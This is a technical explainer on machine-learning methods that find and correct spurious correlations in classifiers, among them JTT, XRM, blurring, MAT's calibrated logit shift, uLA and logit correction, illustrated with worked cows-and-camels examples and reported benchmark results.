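Pezeshki and colleagues isolated the effect of the stopping point on Waterbirds. They passed the groups that each method found to GroupDRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Groups based on training mistakes led to 79% worst-group accuracy if the first network stopped at exactly the right moment, and to 68% if it trained to convergence. Groups from XRM led to 87% at convergence, the same as groups from human labels. (The 79% is lower than Liu and colleagues' own 86.7% for JTT, but the second stage of training was different, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.)

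Holding out data matters late in training because a twin's mistakes on the half it wasn't trained on remain visible, whatever it memorizes about its own half.

JTT needs very few group labels, so Pezeshki and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that a method for finding groups has little point if it needs group labels to work. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, 119 images, and still got 86.9%. With a twentieth, they got 76.0%. Labelling 119 images would take an afternoon at most. The bigger obstacle, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to know about the spurious attribute before labelling it.

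### Blurring the inputs of a finished network

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids both the second network and the stopping point. It starts from a network that has already converged on the whole training set. The network's loss no longer separates the majority from the minority, but Kumar expects its predictions on memorized examples to be fragile because they depend on details of individual images. To find these examples, Kumar blurs every training image and records whether the predicted class changes. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, which removes fine detail but preserves colours and rough shapes.

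The table below compares the share of each Waterbirds group that blurring flags with the share on JTT's list, as implied by Liu and colleagues' figures:

| Group | Training images | Flagged by blurring | On JTT's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 37% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 87.5% |

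Blurring finds 70% of all minority examples, compared with about 49% for JTT. But 37% of the examples it flags are minority examples, compared with about 46% for JTT. The comparison is rough because the networks and their training differed.

Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, sampling equally from the four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when sampling used the true group labels. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose less, from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% with true labels. These results come from a single training run on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur.

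The flags could also arise without memorization. Blurring removes the fine detail of the bird but leaves most of the background visible, so a network that correctly recognizes a landbird on water by its beak or feathers would switch to "waterbird" once the blur hides them. Some of the flags probably arise this way, because Kumar's ERM network got 77.8% of the *new* landbirds on water right, and memorized details cannot help with new images. The flags would be useful for rebalancing in either case, but if this explanation is right, the method depends on a blur that hides the core feature and spares the shortcut. If the shortcut were a fine detail, such as a watermark or a texture, blurring would hide the shortcut instead and might flag the majority. Choosing the perturbation may therefore require some knowledge of the shortcut, even though the method uses no group labels.

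*Let Samples Speak* (2025) looks for examples that lie far from their class average in the network's feature space, without using predictions. Suppose one feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and 95 of 100 cows stand on grass. The average for cows is 0.9, so a cow on grass is 0.1 above it and a cow on sand is 1.9 below it. The approach needs a strong spurious feature, since otherwise the distances mainly reflect other differences between the animals.

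### Choosing between the signals

| Signal | What it measures | Extra cost | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization score from random subsets | How much training on an example improves accuracy on it | 2,000 to 4,000 training runs | None |
| XRM | Whether a network that relies on the shortcut gets a new example wrong | About one training run, repeated for each combination of settings | None |
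| JTT | Whether a network still gets an example wrong after a chosen number of epochs | One shortened training run, repeated for tuning | On a small validation set |
| LfF | How much worse a biased network fits an example than the main network does | A second network, trained alongside the first | On a small validation set |
| Blurring | Whether an example's prediction depends on fine detail | Two predictions per example | None |

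XRM has the best evidence of the methods that need no group labels, with results on seven datasets in its main comparison. It also needs fairly little compute. One run on Waterbirds took 10 minutes, while learning to split, an earlier method that also needs no group labels, took 20 hours on the same hardware. Blurring needs even less compute, but a developer would want to see it work on a second dataset before using it. JTT is still reasonable for anyone who knows the spurious attribute and can label about a hundred examples.

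Most of these methods reduce the score to a yes or no. If a twin misclassifies two images of cows on sand as camels, one with 51% probability and the other with 99%, the cross-mistake rule gives both the same score. MAT instead keeps the twins' held-out logits, so the strength of each mistake can affect how much the example's logits shift.

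## How do held-out probabilities shift a model's logits?

MAT converts each held-out prediction into class probabilities and adds their logarithms to the network's logits during training. For a cow on sand, the added term favours "camel", so the network can only fit the label if its own logits favour "cow" by more than usual. For a cow on grass, the added term already favours "cow", so the network has less to learn. The network classifies new photographs from its own logits, without the added term.

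### From held-out logits to the loss

For every training example x, the reference model supplies one held-out logit rₖ(x) per class k. In practice these come from XRM, from whichever twin did not train on x. Bayat and colleagues divide them by a temperature τ and apply softmax:

q(k | x) = exp(rₖ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ(x)/τ)

A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, and a temperature above 1 evens them out.

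These probabilities can be far too confident, so MAT compares them with the true labels. For each true label y and each held-out class k, it adds up the held-out probabilities and then divides by the total for that held-out class:

J(y, k) = (1/n) Σ q(k | xᵢ), over the examples with yᵢ = y

M(y | k) = J(y, k) / Σ J(y′, k), over all labels y′

M is the calibration matrix. If the reference model predicts "camel" with full confidence for 100 photographs and 10 of them show cows, M(cow | camel) is 0.1. (The direction of the division matters when the classes differ in size. The pseudocode by Bayat and colleagues leaves it unclear, but their formula divides by the total for each held-out class, as here.)

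The calibrated probability of a label is an average of the matrix entries for that label, weighted by the held-out probabilities:

q̄(y | x) = Σₖ M(y | k) q(k | x)

MAT then adds the logarithm of q̄ to the logits z of the network in training, and otherwise uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

p_train(y | x) = exp(z_y(x) + log q̄(y | x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x) + log q̄(j | x))

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ −log p_train(yᵢ | xᵢ)

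Adding log q̄ to a logit is the same as multiplying that class's probability by q̄ and rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. If all the network's logits are zero, p_train is simply q̄. Training therefore starts from the reference model's calibrated answer, and the network has to learn the correction to it.

### The algorithm

1. Run XRM on the training set. For each example, keep the logits from the twin that did not train on it.
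2. Divide the logits by τ and apply softmax to get q.
3. Add up q for each true label to get J, and divide by the total for each held-out class to get the calibration matrix M.
4. Compute q̄ for each example and store its logarithm. These numbers stay fixed from here on.
5. Train a new network. At every step, add the stored logarithms to its logits and update its weights to lower the cross-entropy loss.
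6. Measure worst-group accuracy on the validation set at regular intervals and keep the best network so far. The groups can come from human labels or from XRM's marks. Stop when accuracy has not improved for a set number of steps.
7. Classify new examples with softmax(z), without the shift.

Training the new network takes about as much compute as training an ERM network, since each step only adds one stored number per class. The reference model is not used after training.

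### The cows and camels in numbers

Take 500 cows and 500 camels, with 90% of each on their usual background. Suppose the reference model looks only at the background and gives its usual animal a probability of 0.98 (with τ = 1). The cows then contribute the following to J:

- J(cow, cow) = (450 × 0.98 + 50 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.442
- J(cow, camel) = (450 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.98) / 1,000 = 0.058

The camels give the same two numbers the other way round, so each held-out class has a total of 0.5. Dividing by that total gives M(cow | cow) = 0.884 and M(cow | camel) = 0.116. The calibrated probability of "cow" is therefore

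- on grass: 0.884 × 0.98 + 0.116 × 0.02 = 0.869
- on sand: 0.884 × 0.02 + 0.116 × 0.98 = 0.131

The table below shows how this affects the loss. The last two rows give the margin in the network's own logits at which "cow" reaches a probability of 0.99 in training.

| | Cow on grass | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability of "cow" | 0.869 | 0.131 |
| Loss with zero logits, ERM | 0.69 | 0.69 |
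| Loss with zero logits, MAT | 0.14 | 2.03 |
| Margin needed for 0.99, ERM | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Margin needed for 0.99, MAT | 2.71 | 6.48 |

The shift is 1.89, the natural logarithm of 0.869/0.131. It lowers the required margin by that amount on grass and raises it equally on sand.

### The first step of training

These losses determine how strongly each photograph pulls on the weights. In the earlier linear model with γ = 5, every photograph starts with a pull of 0.5 under ERM. Under MAT, the pull is 0.131 for a cow on grass and 0.869 for a cow on sand.

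The cows on grass and the cows on sand still push the background weight in opposite directions. The majority's push outweighs the minority's by 225 to 25 under ERM, but by only 59 to 43 under MAT. The next table gives the initial growth rates of both weights for several values of the shift.

| Shift | Animal weight | Background weight |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| q̄ = 0.869, as above | 0.21 | 0.16 |
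| q̄ = 0.9, the true frequency | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.98, without calibration | 0.12 | −0.40 |

If the shift matches the true frequency of 90%, the gradients on the background weight cancel exactly, and the network learns the animal first. The simplest explanation of how MAT works is probably that the shift already supplies everything the background can contribute to the training predictions, so adding the background to the network's own logits would not lower the loss.

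With the value of 0.869 from the worked example, the cancellation is only partial. The background weight still grows, but the pulls balance once the background adds 0.31 to the network's margin on grass, compared with 2.20 under ERM. (This ignores the animal and the noise, which change the balance as the network learns them.)

The table leaves out the example-specific features. Under MAT, a photograph of a cow on sand updates the weights for its own pebbles and smudges with a strength of 0.869, compared with 0.5 under ERM. MAT doesn't prevent the network from reaching the larger margin by memorizing the photograph.

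### What the loss would teach with unlimited data

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, we can write down the solution exactly. For a given photograph x, the expected loss is

−Σ_y p(y | x) log p_train(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the true probability of each label in the training distribution. Cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so at the optimum p_train(y | x) = p(y | x). Taking logarithms and moving the shift to the other side gives

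z_y(x) = log p(y | x) − log q̄(y | x) + c(x)

The constant c(x) is the same for every class, so it does not affect predictions. When MAT leaves out the shift at test time, the network's probabilities are proportional to p(y | x)/q̄(y | x). The network learns the information about the label that is in the features but not in the reference model's predictions.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, derive the same ratio for a family of earlier methods, in which the reference model sees only a known shortcut. They also state when the division leaves just the core feature. The core and spurious features must be independent of each other once the label is known, so that cows on sand look like cows on grass apart from the background. In that case

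p(y | x) ∝ p(y | animal) × p(y | background) / p(y)

If q̄ equals p(y | background), dividing by it leaves p(y | animal)/p(y). When the classes are equally common, this is proportional to p(y | animal). Otherwise, the division also removes the effect of class frequencies, so the network classifies as if every class were equally common.

Blurry photographs make the effect visible. Suppose the animal's outline alone would make the correct label 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. For a cow on sand, the background gives odds of 9 to 1 against "cow", so the combined odds are 4 to 9 and an ERM network at its optimum predicts "camel". MAT divides out the background:

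| Probability that the shift gives the usual animal | Blurry cow on sand: probability of "cow" | Blurry camel on sand: probability of "camel" |
|---|---|---|
| No shift (ERM) | 31% | 97% |
| 0.869 | 75% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.98 | 96% | 42% |

With the exact frequency, the network gives both photographs the 80% that the outline justifies. A shift of 0.869 leaves a little of the background's influence in place. The uncalibrated 0.98 removes too much of it, so the network predicts "cow" for a camel on its usual background.

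### If the reference model has learned the animal

The same formula shows a weakness, since the optimal logits leave out anything the reference model uses to predict the label, whether or not it is spurious. If q̄ were equal to p(y | x), the optimal logits would be the same for every class and the network would do no better than chance.

In a milder, more realistic version, the reference model recognizes half of the animals on the unusual background and is fully confident in all its predictions. Its held-out predictions of "cow" are then right 95% of the time. The cows on sand that the reference model classifies correctly start with a loss of only 0.05, so they hardly affect training. The animal weight initially grows at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.18 when the reference model uses only the background.

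How much a reference model learns about the core feature varies by dataset. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on fixed image features that another network had learned from unlabelled pictures. They tested the classifiers on data like the training set and on data in which every group was equally common. On handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time in training, accuracy dropped from 98.9% to 27.0%, so that classifier relied mainly on colour. On CelebA, accuracy dropped from 94.0% to 75.4%. A classifier that used only gender would have scored 50% on the balanced data, so this one had also learned a good deal about hair.

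MAT probably depends on XRM's label flipping more than its formulas suggest, because an ERM model that generalizes fairly well to the minority would make a poor reference.

### What calibration does

Calibration replaces the reference model's confidence with a measure of how often its predictions are right. Calibration is especially necessary with XRM because its label flipping makes the twins overconfident.

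The matrix also limits the shift on any one example. Since q̄ is a weighted average of matrix entries, it always lies between the smallest and largest entries for that label. In the worked example, that range is 0.116 to 0.884, so the shift cannot change the required margin by more than 2.03, however confident the reference model is. Without the matrix, a temperature of 0.1 would turn the reference model's 0.98 into near certainty. A cow on sand would then need a margin of about 43.5 to reach a probability of 0.99, and a single mislabeled photograph could dominate training.

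The rarer the exceptions in the data, the smaller the lowest entry and the larger the possible shift. If the reference model is fully confident and the backgrounds match 99.9% of the labels, the shift can reach 6.9. If a held-out prediction of "cow" were always right, every photograph with that prediction would start with a loss of zero and have no effect on training.

Xiong and colleagues show in theory and in practice that poor calibration of the reference model harms the main model. They prove that, for two classes, once the reference model's calibration error exceeds a threshold, the main model agrees less often with the true rule as that error grows. They also prove that the main model departs from the best prediction for the training distribution exactly when the reference model overestimates that prediction's probability. For example, the blurry camel on sand has a 97.3% true probability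 of being a camel, but the uncalibrated reference model gives 98%, so the main model's prediction changes to "cow".

Their experiments used FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. The wording of the claim often gives the answer away. Xiong and colleagues trained a reference model on the claims alone, calibrated it in two ways, and used its output to shift the main model's predictions. The main results come from two test sets in which the wording no longer helps:

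| Training | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| Shift without calibration | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Shift after adjusting the temperature | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| Shift after Dirichlet calibration | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Like MAT's matrix, Dirichlet calibration can correct each class separately, though it works on the logarithms of the probabilities. It also made the reference model more accurate, so better calibration may not account for the whole gain of 3 to 4 points. Adjusting the temperature doesn't change the predicted class, so its gain of about one point or less is a cleaner estimate of how much correct confidence alone helps.

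Improvements on image classification were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that image classes are less open to dispute than judgements about sentences. The optimum in the cows and camels example supports this explanation. There, an uncalibrated shift of 0.98 changes the prediction for a camel on sand only if the animal alone makes "camel" less than about 84% likely, and most photographs are clearer than that. Calibration may still matter for images during training, because the uncalibrated shift also gave the background weight the wrong sign in the first step.

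### Why such low temperatures?

The temperature is the only setting that MAT adds to ERM. Bayat and colleagues chose it from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in a random search that also covered the learning rate and other settings. These values are surprisingly low. The usual remedy for an overconfident model is a temperature above 1, whereas dividing by 0.1 multiplies every difference between logits by ten. The next table shows what happens to held-out predictions in a task with two classes:

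| Held-out probability at τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 98% | about 100% |
| 60% | 98% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 98% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

At these temperatures, nearly all held-out predictions become one-hot, with a probability of almost 1 for one class and almost 0 for the others. The calibrated probability is then a single column of the matrix, so every photograph that the reference model classifies as "camel" gets practically the same shift. This is an inference from the formulas and the search range, and it depends on the size of the twins' logits. At τ = 0.1, two logits have to differ by 0.3 for the higher class to get a probability of 95%.

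If the inference is right, MAT uses much less of the held-out predictions than its description suggests. Two cows on sand that the twins misclassify with 60% and 99% confidence would get almost the same shift, although Bayat and colleagues describe the adjustments as soft and specific to each example. With two classes, the label and the predicted class define the same four groups as XRM's marks. Any advantage of MAT over training on those groups would then have to come mostly from the loss function, not from finer scores.

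Low temperatures do have a benefit, because the calibration formula is accurate only for one-hot predictions. In the worked example, the calibrated probability was 0.869 although the true frequency is 0.9. The error would have been larger if the reference model had been well calibrated. If it had given the usual animal exactly 0.9, the formula would have returned 0.756. The error arises because the matrix already averages over the reference model's uncertainty, and multiplying by q averages over it again. With τ = 0.1, the held-out predictions in the example are almost one-hot, and the formula returns 0.9. This may be part of why low temperatures work, although Bayat and colleagues do not give it as a reason.

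An earlier method by Tsirigotis and colleagues, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), uses one shift per predicted class by design. It builds nearly the same matrix from temperature-scaled probabilities, then takes the column for the reference model's top class:

z_y(x) + η log M(y | predicted class of x)

The factor η sets the strength of the shift, and η = 0 gives ERM. At low temperatures, MAT's shift is almost the same as uLA's with η = 1. The main remaining difference is that MAT uses held-out predictions, while uLA's reference model predicts on the same examples that its last layer trained on. Tsirigotis and colleagues rely on the fixed features below that layer to keep the model from fitting the training set completely.

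Experiments by Tsirigotis and colleagues also suggest that a single shift per predicted class can be enough. They compared uLA with a version that used the true spurious attribute in place of the predicted class. The two versions performed similarly on CelebA and on a set of corrupted images of everyday objects, but very differently on photographs of coloured shapes where some combinations of colour and shape never occurred in training. The researchers attribute uLA's improvement over other methods on the coloured shapes to the pretrained features rather than the shift.

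### What the theory proves

The theorem by Bayat and colleagues covers only the failure of ERM, and their paper has no matching theorem showing that MAT recovers the core feature. Their only formal result about the shift is a short lemma proving that multiplying class probabilities by weights is the same as adding the logarithms of the weights to the logits. The lemma is useful algebra, but it does not establish which features a network will learn.

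Tsirigotis and colleagues come closer to a guarantee when the spurious attribute of every training example is known. They shift each label's logit by the logarithm of that label's frequency given the attribute. If the shifted model can represent the true probabilities, the network that minimizes the expected loss also maximizes a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy, the average of the groups' accuracies. The bound is the accuracy at predicting the label and the attribute together, which can be well below the accuracy at predicting the label alone. The average can also be high when accuracy in one group is low. Applying the result to MAT requires assuming that the held-out predictions reveal the attribute.

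Both this guarantee and the optimum derived above in effect assume unlimited data, so memorizing gains nothing. They therefore leave out the problem MAT is supposed to solve, which is that ERM fails because it memorizes a finite training set. With clear photographs, p(y | x) is 1 for the correct animal, so the log-odds are infinite and subtracting a finite shift doesn't change them. ERM and MAT then have the same optimum, and both classify every photograph correctly.

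The calculation for the first step of training does apply to finite data, and it explains why MAT should learn the animal earlier. But it doesn't establish whether a fixed shift keeps its effect through long training, so Bayat and colleagues' simulations are more direct evidence. In the same artificial data where ERM memorized the minority through its noise, MAT learned the core feature and did well on new examples from both groups. In the version with two spurious features, ERM did no better than chance on the smallest group, while MAT reached nearly perfect test accuracy in every group.

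## How does this differ from logit adjustment by class or group frequency?

MAT's loss has several predecessors. They all train a network on

p_train(y | x) ∝ exp(z_y(x) + η log q(y | x))

and then classify new examples with the logits z alone. MAT fixes the strength η at 1. The methods differ mainly in q, the probabilities behind the shift.

The simplest choice of q is each class's share of the training data. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) used this to help with rare classes. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) took q from a model given only a known shortcut, an approach called a product of experts. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced logit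 correction (LC), which uses group frequencies and estimates the groups with a second network. The first author, Sheng Liu, is not the Liu who led the work on JTT. The table adds uLA and MAT.

| Method | q(y given x) | Source of q | Strength η | Needed besides class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-frequency adjustment | Share of class y | Label counts | 1 or tuned | Nothing |
| Product of experts | Prediction from the shortcut alone | A model that sees only the shortcut | 1, or learned for each example | Knowledge of the shortcut |
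| LC | Share of the group with label y and the estimated attribute | A biased network, trained alongside the main one | 1 | Group labels on a validation set |
| uLA | Frequency of label y given the predicted class | A linear classifier on fixed features, scored on its own training examples | Tuned, from 1 to 3 | Nothing |
| MAT | Calibrated held-out probability of y | XRM's twins, each scored on the other's half | 1 | Nothing, or group labels on a validation set |

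### Class frequencies

When some classes are rare, ERM favours the common ones. Menon and colleagues therefore measured the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the classes. If the true probabilities were known, the prediction that minimizes this error would be

argmax_y P(y | x)/P(y) = argmax_y P(x | y)

To adjust logits by class frequency, a developer can either train with ERM and subtract log P(y) from the logits afterwards, or add log P(y) to the logits during training and leave it out at test time. Doing both would correct for class frequency twice. Menon and colleagues prove that the training version is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data the network that minimizes the loss also minimizes the balanced error.

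They tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, thinned so that the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The balanced error was 27.2% with ERM, 22.6% with the correction after training and 22.3% with the shift in the loss. The correction after training reached 19.1% when its strength was chosen in hindsight. Menon and colleagues attribute the benefit of tuning the strength to the poor calibration of neural networks. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) refines the correction by replacing the class counts with the average of the trained model's own predictions. In the paper's main comparison, this improved all twelve published results by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

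### Why class frequencies cannot remove a shortcut

With 500 cows and 500 camels, each class has a share of 0.5, so the class-frequency shift adds log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 to both logits. This doesn't change the softmax output, so the loss equals the ERM loss, even though 450 of the cows stand on grass.

Unequal classes don't help either. Suppose there are 900 cows and 100 camels, still with 90% of each on their usual background. The next table gives the odds of "cow" given only the background.

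| Background | Cows | Camels | Odds of "cow" | After dividing by class frequency | After dividing by group frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 810 | 10 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Sand | 90 | 90 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 |

Dividing by class frequency turns this dataset into the one with 500 of each animal but leaves the shortcut intact. On sand, the shortcut becomes stronger because the large number of cows had been offsetting it.

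The same problem occurs with the real counts in Waterbirds. A class-frequency shift favours "landbird" by 1.20 on every training image, because 77% of the birds are landbirds. A shift by the true group frequencies favours "landbird" by 4.13 on land but "waterbird" by 1.75 on water, so the class shift is in the wrong direction for images on water.

Adjustment by class frequency assumes that P(x | y) is the same in training and in use, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) spells out. The classes may become more or less common, but the mix of cow photographs must stay the same. A shortcut breaks that assumption, because 10% of the cows are on sand in training and perhaps 50% in use. Adjustment by group needs only P(x | y, a) to stay the same, so it allows the mix of backgrounds within each class to change.

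### Known shortcuts

One of the tasks Clark and colleagues studied was answering questions about pictures. The most common answer to questions beginning with "What sport" was "tennis" in their training data but "skiing" in their test data. Their reference model received only the question type as input. They used its predictions as q, so the main network could not reduce its training loss by learning that the answer to "What sport" questions is usually tennis.

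He et al. did the same for pairs of sentences, where a reference model given only the second sentence reached 61.8% accuracy, against 34.2% for always guessing the most common label. They also worked out that, with the shift, an example's gradient is zero if the reference model is certain of the correct label, and is the ordinary ERM gradient if the reference model gives every label the same probability.

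Another of their reference models used the words of both sentences without their order and reached 81.2% accuracy. Some of that accuracy must come from the meaning of the sentences, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and the main network then gets a weaker training signal for learning that part. MAT has the same weakness when its twins recognize the animal.

The formula also assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails. They put a token at the start of the second sentence that matched the label 90% of the time in four-fifths of the examples and was random in the rest. A second token, at the end of the sentence, indicated which of the two groups the example belonged to. The reference model received only the first token, while the main network received both.

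The main network learned to cancel the shift wherever the first token was random. When the shift was removed at test time, the network gave the class indicated by the random token a probability of only 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. Clark and colleagues then let the network learn the strength η of the shift separately for each example. The learned strength was 0.00 where the token was random and about 1.91 elsewhere, and the probability rose to 34.5%.

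This freedom lets the network set the strength to zero everywhere, which reduces training to ERM. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this, but they had to tune it on the test set.

MAT has a fixed strength and can overcorrect in the same way. Suppose the background predicts the animal 90% of the time overall but only 50% of the time in zoos. The calibration matrix averages over zoo and non-zoo photographs, so a zoo photograph with a sand background gets a shift of 9 to 1 towards "camel" even though the true odds from the background are even. If the network can recognize a zoo, it does best by leaning towards "cow" on such photographs.

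### Group frequencies without group labels

LC and uLA use the class that a biased network predicts as a stand-in for the attribute, so nobody has to name the shortcut. For example, a prediction of "camel" stands in for a sandy background.

LC trains its biased network at the same time as the main one, with the loss that LfF uses to keep a network on the shortcut. It estimates the share of each group with the same formula as MAT's matrix J, except that the biased network is still changing. Liu and colleagues found that updating the estimate once per pass through the data worked much worse than updating it with every batch, probably because the old estimate no longer fitted the network. MAT and uLA avoid the problem by finishing the reference model first. (The pseudo-code for LC, read literally, averages the biased network's confidence within each group and so would not estimate the group's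 share. The formula for J is the safer guide.)

Treating each predicted class as one attribute value did little harm in a test with coloured digits, although it looks like a strong assumption. When two digits shared a colour, or one digit had two usual colours, giving LC the true pattern changed accuracy by less than one point.

LC also blends suspected minority images with majority images of the same class, which complicates comparisons with other methods. In a portrait dataset used to predict age, with gender as the spurious attribute, minority accuracy was 56.9% with ERM, 63.2% with blending alone, 66.5% with the logit shift alone, and 69.7% with both.

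uLA's linear classifier uses self-supervised features, which a network has learned from unlabelled pictures. (On Waterbirds, the features came from an ordinary ImageNet network instead.) The main network starts from the same features and then trains all its layers.

Unlike MAT, uLA tunes the strength of the shift, η. Tsirigotis and colleagues used η = 1 on corrupted images of everyday objects, 1.5 on CelebA and 3 on Waterbirds. The last value is hard to reconcile with the theory. If q were exact, η = 3 would divide by the cube of the background's odds, 729 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. With unlimited data, the network would then classify a blurry cow on grass as a camel, even though the outline favours "cow" by 4 to 1. A strength of 3 can only be useful if it makes up for something the theory leaves out, such as a poor estimate of the groups or the large margins that networks reach on finite data.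 Tsirigotis and colleagues describe η as a correction for the main network's calibration errors.

### When the formulas coincide

LC adds log P(y, a) to the logits, whereas uLA uses log p(y | a). These give the same softmax, because

log P(y, a) = log p(y | a) + log p(a)

and the last term is the same for every class. In the example with 500 of each animal, the two groups on grass have shares of 0.45 and 0.05, and the two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 given grass. The logits differ by log 9 = 2.20 either way. The loss and its gradients are therefore identical too. The equality fails only for LC's blended images, where LC averages the shares of two groups before taking the logarithm, so the frequency of each background matters.

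MAT becomes uLA with η = 1 if the held-out predictions are one-hot. MAT normally averages the matrix entries for a label, weighted by the held-out probabilities. With a one-hot prediction, only the entry M(y | k*) for the predicted class k* remains, which is uLA's shift except that the matrix comes from a different reference model. At the temperatures Bayat and colleagues searched, the predictions are likely to be nearly one-hot.

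At the other extreme, the reference model learns nothing and gives every photograph the same probabilities. Then every column of M equals the class frequencies, and MAT becomes the method of Menon and colleagues. How much MAT differs from class-frequency adjustment therefore depends on what the reference model has learned.

For classes, Menon and colleagues expect correcting the logits after training and shifting them in the loss to give the same solution when the loss is convex, but probably different solutions for neural networks. In their tests the two methods performed similarly, with a slight advantage for the shift in the loss. The timing probably matters more for a shortcut. If an ERM network has learned only the background and memorized the exceptions, subtracting the background's 2.20 from its logits leaves no information for classifying a new photograph. The shift has to be applied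 during training, while the network can still learn to recognize the animal.

### What is new in MAT

MAT is the first of the methods compared here to build the logit shift from predictions by networks that did not train on the example. Earlier methods already added a shift in training and dropped it at test time, and uLA had almost the same matrix. XRM had already used held-out predictions, but to form groups.

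If a reference model had memorized its whole training set, its predicted class would always match the label, so the loss would start at zero and the main network would learn nothing.

The earlier methods avoid this in other ways. Clark and colleagues warn in a footnote that their reference model could overfit because it trains on the same data as the main model, but add that it is usually too simple for that to be a problem. uLA relies on features that stay fixed, and LC relies on its special loss. When Liu and colleagues set that loss close to ordinary cross-entropy, LC's accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.2%, compared with 90.7% at the best setting.

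Held-out predictions are a more direct solution, and they work with a reference model of any size. It is unclear how much they add to MAT's accuracy. A clean test would keep MAT's loss and change only whether the reference model had trained on the examples it scores. The main comparison by Bayat and colleagues instead takes the results for LC and uLA from the original papers, where pretraining and tuning also differed.

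### What the group shift is optimal for

Liu and colleagues prove that a group shift leads to the best possible group-balanced accuracy, the average of the groups' accuracies. They first show that the best prediction for an example x is

argmax_y Σₐ P(y, a | x)/P(y, a)

Dividing by P(y, a) gives every group the same total weight, however many examples it has. The average over groups then becomes a sum over photographs, and for each photograph the best choice is the label with the largest weight.

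If each photograph has only one background, aₓ, the sum has a single term, and the rule becomes

argmax_y [log P(y | x) − log P(y, aₓ)]

An ideal ERM network gives the blurry cow on sand a 31% probability of being a cow. Cows on sand have a group share of 0.05, and camels on sand have a share of 0.45. Dividing each probability by its group's share gives 0.31/0.05 = 6.2 for "cow" and 0.69/0.45 = 1.5 for "camel". The best prediction is therefore "cow", by 4 to 1, which is the same ratio as the outline alone gives.

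For LC's loss to reach this optimum, four things have to hold:

- The data are unlimited, and the network can represent the true probabilities.
- The group frequencies are correct.
- Every example has exactly one value of the attribute, and the input reveals it.
- Examples within a group look the same in training and in use.

Tsirigotis and colleagues also prove a lower bound for known attributes that does not require the third condition but is a weaker guarantee. The two results agree when the input always reveals the attribute. Predicting the label and the attribute together is then no harder than predicting the label alone, so the bound equals the group-balanced accuracy.

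Neither result covers the methods as people use them, with a predicted class in place of the attribute. If the reference model correctly classifies some of the cows on sand, they go in the same cell as the cows on grass, and the loss balances the wrong groups.

### The average and the worst group

The best classifier for the average over groups may not be the best for the worst group. Suppose a classifier gets every photograph on grass right. On sand, 60% of the camels show a hump, and the other 40% face the camera and look exactly like cows. A sand photograph without a hump is then more typical of cows than of camels, so the rule above always answers "cow". A classifier that sometimes answers "camel" does better on the worst group:

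| Answer for sand photographs without a hump | Cows on sand | Camels on sand | Average of four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cow" | 100% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| "Cow" 71% of the time | 71% | 71% | 86% | 71% |

The conflict disappears if the core feature determines every label, because one classifier can then be perfect in all groups. A high average also limits how low worst-group accuracy can be. With G groups, worst-group accuracy is at least 1 − G × (1 − average). For four groups, an average of 90% guarantees at least 60%, as in the first row, and an average of 99% guarantees at least 96%. For 16 groups, an average of 90% gives no guarantee because the bound is negative.

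Model selection can favour the worst group even though the loss does not. MAT keeps the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. For uLA, Tsirigotis and colleagues avoid labelling the attribute by sorting the validation examples into cells by true label and the reference model's predicted class. They then score each model by either the average or the minimum of the cell accuracies.

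They found the minimum more suitable when there are few classes, and used it on Waterbirds and CelebA. This is probably because of the number of cells. Two classes give the same four cells as XRM's marks, but ten classes give 100 cells, compared with 20 for XRM. If 1% of 5,000 validation images break the correlation, about 50 images are spread over 90 cells, and a single mistake can reduce the minimum to zero.

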